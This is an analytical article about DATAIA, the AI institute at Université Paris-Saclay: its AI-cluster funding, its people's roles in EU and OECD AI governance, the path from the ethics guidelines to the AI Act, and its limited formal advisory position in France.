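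The auditors were much more critical of the delays. Three years passed between the first announcement of the clusters, in November 2021, and the first commitment of money, in November 2024. The auditors blamed the complicated management of France 2030 and the habit of saving political decisions for events such as the VivaTech trade fair, but accepted that careful evaluation had also taken time. Judging by the ANR's calendar, evaluation seems to have caused the smaller part of the delay. The government took nineteen months to publish the call, the assessment took another ten, and the prime minister signed the decision more than five months after Macron had announced the winners. The state gave the 3IA institutes bridging money during the wait, but the auditors mention none for DATAIA. By the end of June 2025, the state had paid out 61 million of the 360 million euros.

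It is too early to judge the results. Together, the nine clusters are supposed to increase the number of people they train in AI from about 39,000 in 2023 to more than 100,000 a year by 2030. The ANR was due to take its first measurements in 2026.

The auditors' most serious reservation was that the grants mainly pay for fixed-term contracts and hourly teaching, with no assurance that the posts will continue. A university cannot build a permanent degree course on such posts. DATAIA's programme has the same weakness, since its new chairs last three years and the money for SaclAI-School runs out in 2027. The state had planned a 40-million-euro scheme that would fund chairs only where universities created permanent posts, but postponed it to the third phase of the strategy.

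## DATAIA's people in French, European and OECD governance of AI

People connected with DATAIA have advised the French government, the European Commission and the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, on how to govern AI. Such bodies often appoint people as individuals, so a member of the institute who holds a seat does not necessarily represent it. A seat also does not prove influence, because some members of a large committee may contribute far more than others. Assessing each person's role therefore requires knowing in what capacity they served and whether any record connects them with particular parts of a text.

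### Nozha Boujemaa and the European expert group

Nozha Boujemaa, DATAIA's first director, held the most prominent of these positions. In 2018, after an open selection, the European Commission named her to its High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence (AI HLEG), whose 52 members came from universities, companies and civil society. Bdaily, a British business site, carried the university's press release under the headline *Université Paris-Saclay to advise EU on AI strategy*. Despite the headline, the text described only the appointment of Boujemaa, identified as director of DATAIA, and no advisory role for the university itself.

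The Commission asked the group to propose ethics guidelines and to advise on medium- and long-term questions about AI. The group also steered the European AI Alliance, a forum where outsiders could comment on its work. Boujemaa became the group's vice-chair, under Pekka Ala-Pietilä, a former president of Nokia.

The group published draft guidelines in December 2018, received more than 500 comments and presented the final, non-binding *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* in April 2019. It defined trustworthy AI as lawful, ethical and robust. It derived seven requirements from four principles (respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability) and provided a long list of questions for developers to ask about their own systems.

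It is hard to establish how much of the text Boujemaa wrote. The OECD credits her, in the short biography *Nozha Boujemaa*, with having "led the development" of the guidelines, but people often supply such biographies themselves, and there is no known Commission record of her share of the drafting. The claim is plausible for a vice-chair, but the group issued the guidelines collectively. Even members who helped draft the text could not be sure their wording would survive. Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher in the group, had worked on a list of "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never allow. In April 2019 he complained in the newspaper *Der Tagesspiegel* that they had ended up as mere "critical concerns".

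Boujemaa left DATAIA that year. According to her CV at aivancity, a private AI school near Paris, she was director from 2017 to 2019 and vice-chair from 2018 to 2019. The CV doesn't include months, so it is unclear whether she was still director when the group presented the guidelines. She then joined Median Technologies, a medical imaging company, and later worked on digital ethics for IKEA and digital trust for the sports retailer Decathlon.

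She had also advised public bodies long before DATAIA existed. Her Inria page lists expert work for the French parliament on a digital economy law, for the interior ministry, and for research programmes of the European Commission and the US National Science Foundation. The Commission probably valued this record at least as much as her connection to an institute that was about a year old.

### From the guidelines to the AI Act

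The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, adopted much of the guidelines. When the Commission proposed the Act in 2021, it said it had derived the requirements for high-risk systems from the guidelines, which more than 350 organisations had tried out. High-risk systems include those used in recruitment, credit scoring and policing, where errors can seriously harm people.

| Requirement in the guidelines | Treatment in the AI Act |
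|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | Binding for high-risk systems: people must be able to monitor and stop them |
| Technical robustness and safety | Binding for high-risk systems: accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity |
| Privacy and data governance | Binding rules on the quality of data; privacy falls mainly under the EU's data protection law |
| Transparency | Binding: logs and instructions for high-risk systems; users must know when they are dealing with a chatbot |
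| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Partly binding: developers must check data for bias, and some users must assess effects on fundamental rights |
| Societal and environmental well-being | Mostly left to voluntary codes of conduct |
| Accountability | Binding for high-risk systems: quality management, conformity checks and reports of serious incidents |

The Act's preamble also lists all seven as non-binding principles and recommends them as a basis for codes of conduct. A developer of a low-risk system can therefore ignore most of them, while a developer of recruitment software must legally meet several.

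The Act drew on the guidelines, but they did not contain its division of systems by level of risk, its outright bans or its separate rules for general-purpose models. The member states and the European Parliament also negotiated the text for about three years. Even a complete record of who drafted the guidelines would therefore not show who shaped the law.

The requirements are also still quite abstract. Arnaud Latil, a legal scholar who represents Sorbonne University on a forum that advises the Commission on the Act, asked who could be against human oversight, then what it meant in a line of code or an industrial process. He expected the rules for high-risk systems to apply from 2 December 2027, more than eight years after the guidelines. In the meantime, companies have had to rely on voluntary guidance. The introductory guide to trustworthy AI from Hub France IA, a French industry association,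 has a section on the expert group's guidelines, followed by one on adapting principles to their context.

### The OECD's expert group

The OECD was drafting its own AI principles during the same months, with the help of an expert group called AIGO. Boujemaa and Jim Kurose of the US National Science Foundation moderated the group's subgroup on the life cycle of AI systems. The OECD listed her as an invited expert and director of research at Inria, without mentioning DATAIA. France had two delegates of its own, including Bertrand Pailhès, the national coordinator for the AI strategy, so she was not representing the government either.

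The OECD adopted its principles in May 2019. The accompanying definitions divide a system's life cycle into four phases:

1. design, data and models
2. verification and validation
3. deployment
4. operation and monitoring

The phases can repeat and need not follow this order. The division is useful because different people control different phases. For example, a hospital that buys a diagnostic tool usually cannot inspect the tool's training data, but it can record the tool's errors on its own patients.

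This part of the text matches the work of Boujemaa's subgroup, so it is better evidence of her influence than the broader claim in her biography that she coordinated the OECD's work on trustworthy AI principles. However, the match doesn't distinguish her contribution from those of Kurose and the other members, and software engineers had long thought in terms of life cycles. Another subgroup, moderated by Marko Grobelnik and Javier Juárez Mojica, handled the OECD's definition of an AI system, which the EU later followed closely in the AI Act.

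Boujemaa continued this work after leaving DATAIA. She co-chaired an OECD working group on putting trustworthy AI into practice, and her biography describes her as co-chair of the expert group on risk and accountability. She stayed involved at the OECD through several changes of employer, which is good evidence that she took part in her own right rather than as the institute's representative.

### TransAlgo

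While directing DATAIA, Boujemaa also led TransAlgo, an Inria research platform on the transparency and accountability of algorithms. Inria had set it up at the request of Axelle Lemaire, then secretary of state for digital affairs. French debate on the subject had grown heated over Admission Post-Bac, the opaque algorithm that helped allocate school-leavers to university courses.

In *Algorithms to keep other algorithms in line!*, an article by the French telecoms company Orange, Boujemaa explained that the platform's ultimate aim was to develop algorithms that could audit other algorithms. She also wanted designers to make systems "accountable by design", so that they complied with legal and ethical rules from the outset. Her example was a satnav. A driver cannot tell whether it picked a route because it is the fastest or because it passes certain businesses. An auditor without access to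 the code could send the satnav thousands of requests and look for detours that do not save time.

Laurence Devillers, an AI researcher at the CNRS and the Sorbonne, explained in the same article that the problem had become harder because machine-learning systems take their behaviour largely from data, which can introduce biases their developers never intended. Developers had written the rules of early expert systems themselves and could easily check them.

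TransAlgo and DATAIA were closely linked. Institut DATAIA presented Boujemaa to journalists in 2018 as head of both, and *Transalgo and DataIA* (2017), a conference paper, paired them in its title. But TransAlgo belonged to Inria, and there is no evidence that DATAIA had authority over it or that Lemaire's request extended to the institute. Boujemaa very likely drew on her TransAlgo experience when working on the European guidelines, but that doesn't show that their transparency requirement came from the platform. Transparency was already a common demand in Europe, and the expert group could hardly have left it out.

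### Saclay researchers on French advisory bodies

Researchers from the Saclay plateau have repeatedly taken part in France's consultations on AI, but many were only loosely connected to DATAIA. The table lists their advisory work and their documented ties to the institute.

| Person | Advisory work | Tie to DATAIA |
|---|---|---|
| Bertrand Braunschweig | France IA working groups (2017) | Director of the Inria centre that steered DATAIA |
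| Laurence Devillers | France IA working groups; digital ethics committee | Later held one of the research chairs that DATAIA counts |
| Nicolas Vayatis | France IA working groups | None documented; absent from DATAIA's 2018 list of experts |
| Marc Schoenauer | Co-author of the Villani report (2018) | On the 2018 list as an Inria researcher |
| Alexandra Bensamoun | France IA, legal questions; AI Commission (2023–2024) | Post in DATAIA's executive office in 2018 |
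| Célia Zolynski | Digital ethics committee; commission on generative AI (2026) | Post in DATAIA's executive office in 2018 |
| Gaël Varoquaux | AI Commission | On the 2018 list as an Inria researcher |
| Nozha Boujemaa | AI Commission | Former director |

France IA was a government consultation that ran from January to March 2017. Its members could not really have spoken for DATAIA, which was only just being set up. The earliest dated position in DATAIA's list of experts is Frédéric Pascal's, who joined the executive office in September 2017. The list includes both people who worked for DATAIA and people whom its founding institutions offered for interviews. Schoenauer belongs to the second group. He ran a machine-learning team at Inria's Saclay centre, and his work on the Villani report is better credited to him and Inria than to DATAIA.

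The two lawyers had firmer ties. Bensamoun, who co-led the legal part of the France IA report, was a project officer in DATAIA's executive office by April 2018 and wrote about liability and ethics in AI. She also sat on the culture ministry's advisory council on copyright, for which she had led several reports. Zolynski held the same DATAIA position and sat on both the copyright council and the foresight committee of the CNIL, the data protection authority. DATAIA wanted to connect computer science with law, so it made sense to recruit people already close to regulators. However, the two owed their government appointments to their standing as lawyers.

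Christine Balagué, a management professor whom DATAIA described as a member, was vice-president of the national digital council from 2013 to 2015, before the institute existed. In 2018 she and Devillers sat on CERNA, a committee on the ethics of digital research.

The government created the AI Commission in September 2023 to advise it on the next stage of its AI policy. Its chairs were the economist Philippe Aghion and Anne Bouverot, who later organised the Paris AI summit. Three of its fifteen members appear in DATAIA's list from 2018. By 2023, Boujemaa worked for IKEA, Varoquaux was still at Inria, and Bensamoun was a professor at Université Paris-Saclay. The commission included the serving director of PRAIRIE, the 3IA in Paris, Isabelle Ryl, but only a former director of DATAIA.

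Devillers and Zolynski also sat on the national pilot committee for digital ethics, which the government set up in December 2019 and which published an opinion on chatbots in 2021. Zolynski later joined a commission on generative AI and vulnerability, run by the Council for AI and Digital Affairs (CIANum). Serena Villata, a computer scientist at the CNRS, co-chaired it, according to CNRS's *IA : tous vulnérables*. The commission examined people's emotional attachment to chatbots, the effect of AI on their ability to decide for themselves and the particular risks for children. CIANum's member list gives Zolynski's university as Paris 1 Panthéon-Sorbonne, so she no longer counts as a Saclay researcher. Another member, the psychiatrist Amine Benyamina, was from Université Paris-Saclay but has no documented tie to DATAIA.

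### The institute's formal position today

There is no evidence that DATAIA has a formal role in steering the national AI strategy, evaluating AI systems for the state or applying the AI Act. Inria coordinates the research part of the national strategy, while DATAIA is in charge of AI strategy only for its own university. Wassermann's presentation of the institute in June 2025 covered its research calls, scientific events, training and the cluster, but had no section on advising government. It reported 46 industrial partners, 27 of them small or medium-sized companies.

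France opened its national institute for AI evaluation and security, INESIA, on 31 January 2025. LNE (2025), the national metrology laboratory, lists four members: itself, Inria, the cybersecurity agency ANSSI and PEReN, a government unit that analyses digital platforms. Indiplomacy reported that the prime minister's secretariat for defence and national security leads INESIA with the economy ministry's enterprise directorate. LNE alone has carried out more than 1,500 evaluations of AI systems. The organisations involved are mostly state bodies with security or technical testing duties, so a university institute would have been an unusual choice.

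DATAIA's researchers may still contribute through Inria, one of the institute's founding members. In September 2026 Inria launched a €13.5 million research programme on evaluating the safety and reliability of AI systems, under France 2030. *Lancement du programme Évaluation de l'IA* (2026), published in the research news digest LaLIST, names no other institution, so it is unclear whether Saclay laboratories will take part.

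The European Commission appointed two advisory bodies for the AI Act on 1 June 2026, according to its announcement *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). One is a Scientific Panel of 60 experts on general-purpose models, who can alert the Commission's AI Office to systemic risks. They serve in a personal capacity, so none of them represents DATAIA or any other institute. The Commission allowed at most three nationals of any country, and the French members are Céline Castets-Renard, Raja Chatila and Tom David. Its list gives the members' nationalities but not their employers, so it does not show whether any of them works at Saclay.

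The other body, the Advisory Forum, is the more interesting comparison because organisations can join. The European Commission chose 174 members from more than 700 applicants to advise on matters such as technical standards and practical difficulties with the Act. Sorbonne University won a place through SCAI, its AI centre. Its accounts of the other French members conflict. SCAI's *Sorbonne University has been appointed as a European expert in artificial intelligence!* (2026) called Sorbonne the only French university on the forum, alongside Inria and the CEA, but Latil also listed the CNRS and the University of Rennes, home of the SequoIA cluster.

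Paris-Saclay appears in neither account. Inria, the CNRS and the CEA, which helped to found DATAIA, hold seats on the forum in their own right. It is not known whether Paris-Saclay applied. If Latil's account is correct, two other IA-Cluster universities have obtained the kind of institutional mandate that DATAIA lacks.

### Frédéric Pascal's public positions

Pascal, the current director, is a professor of signal processing and statistics at CentraleSupélec. He has belonged to DATAIA since its first year, when he became its programme coordinator. His documented public statements as director concern the running of the cluster, and none are known on the AI Act, INESIA or the direction of the national strategy. Boujemaa, by contrast, argued publicly for algorithmic accountability while she ran the institute, although Pascal also has a much larger teaching programme to run.

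The institute itself has taken at least one step with a political side. In February 2025, after the AI Action Summit in Paris, it brought Paris-Saclay into an alliance of fourteen French universities and other higher education institutions with the AI company Mistral and the trade association EdTech France. Université Paris-Saclay (2025) described the aim as bringing reliable AI into these institutions in keeping with European values such as frugality and sovereignty. The commitment is in DATAIA's own name and favours a French supplier, but it concerns the universities' own use of AI and gives the institute no role in regulating its use by others.
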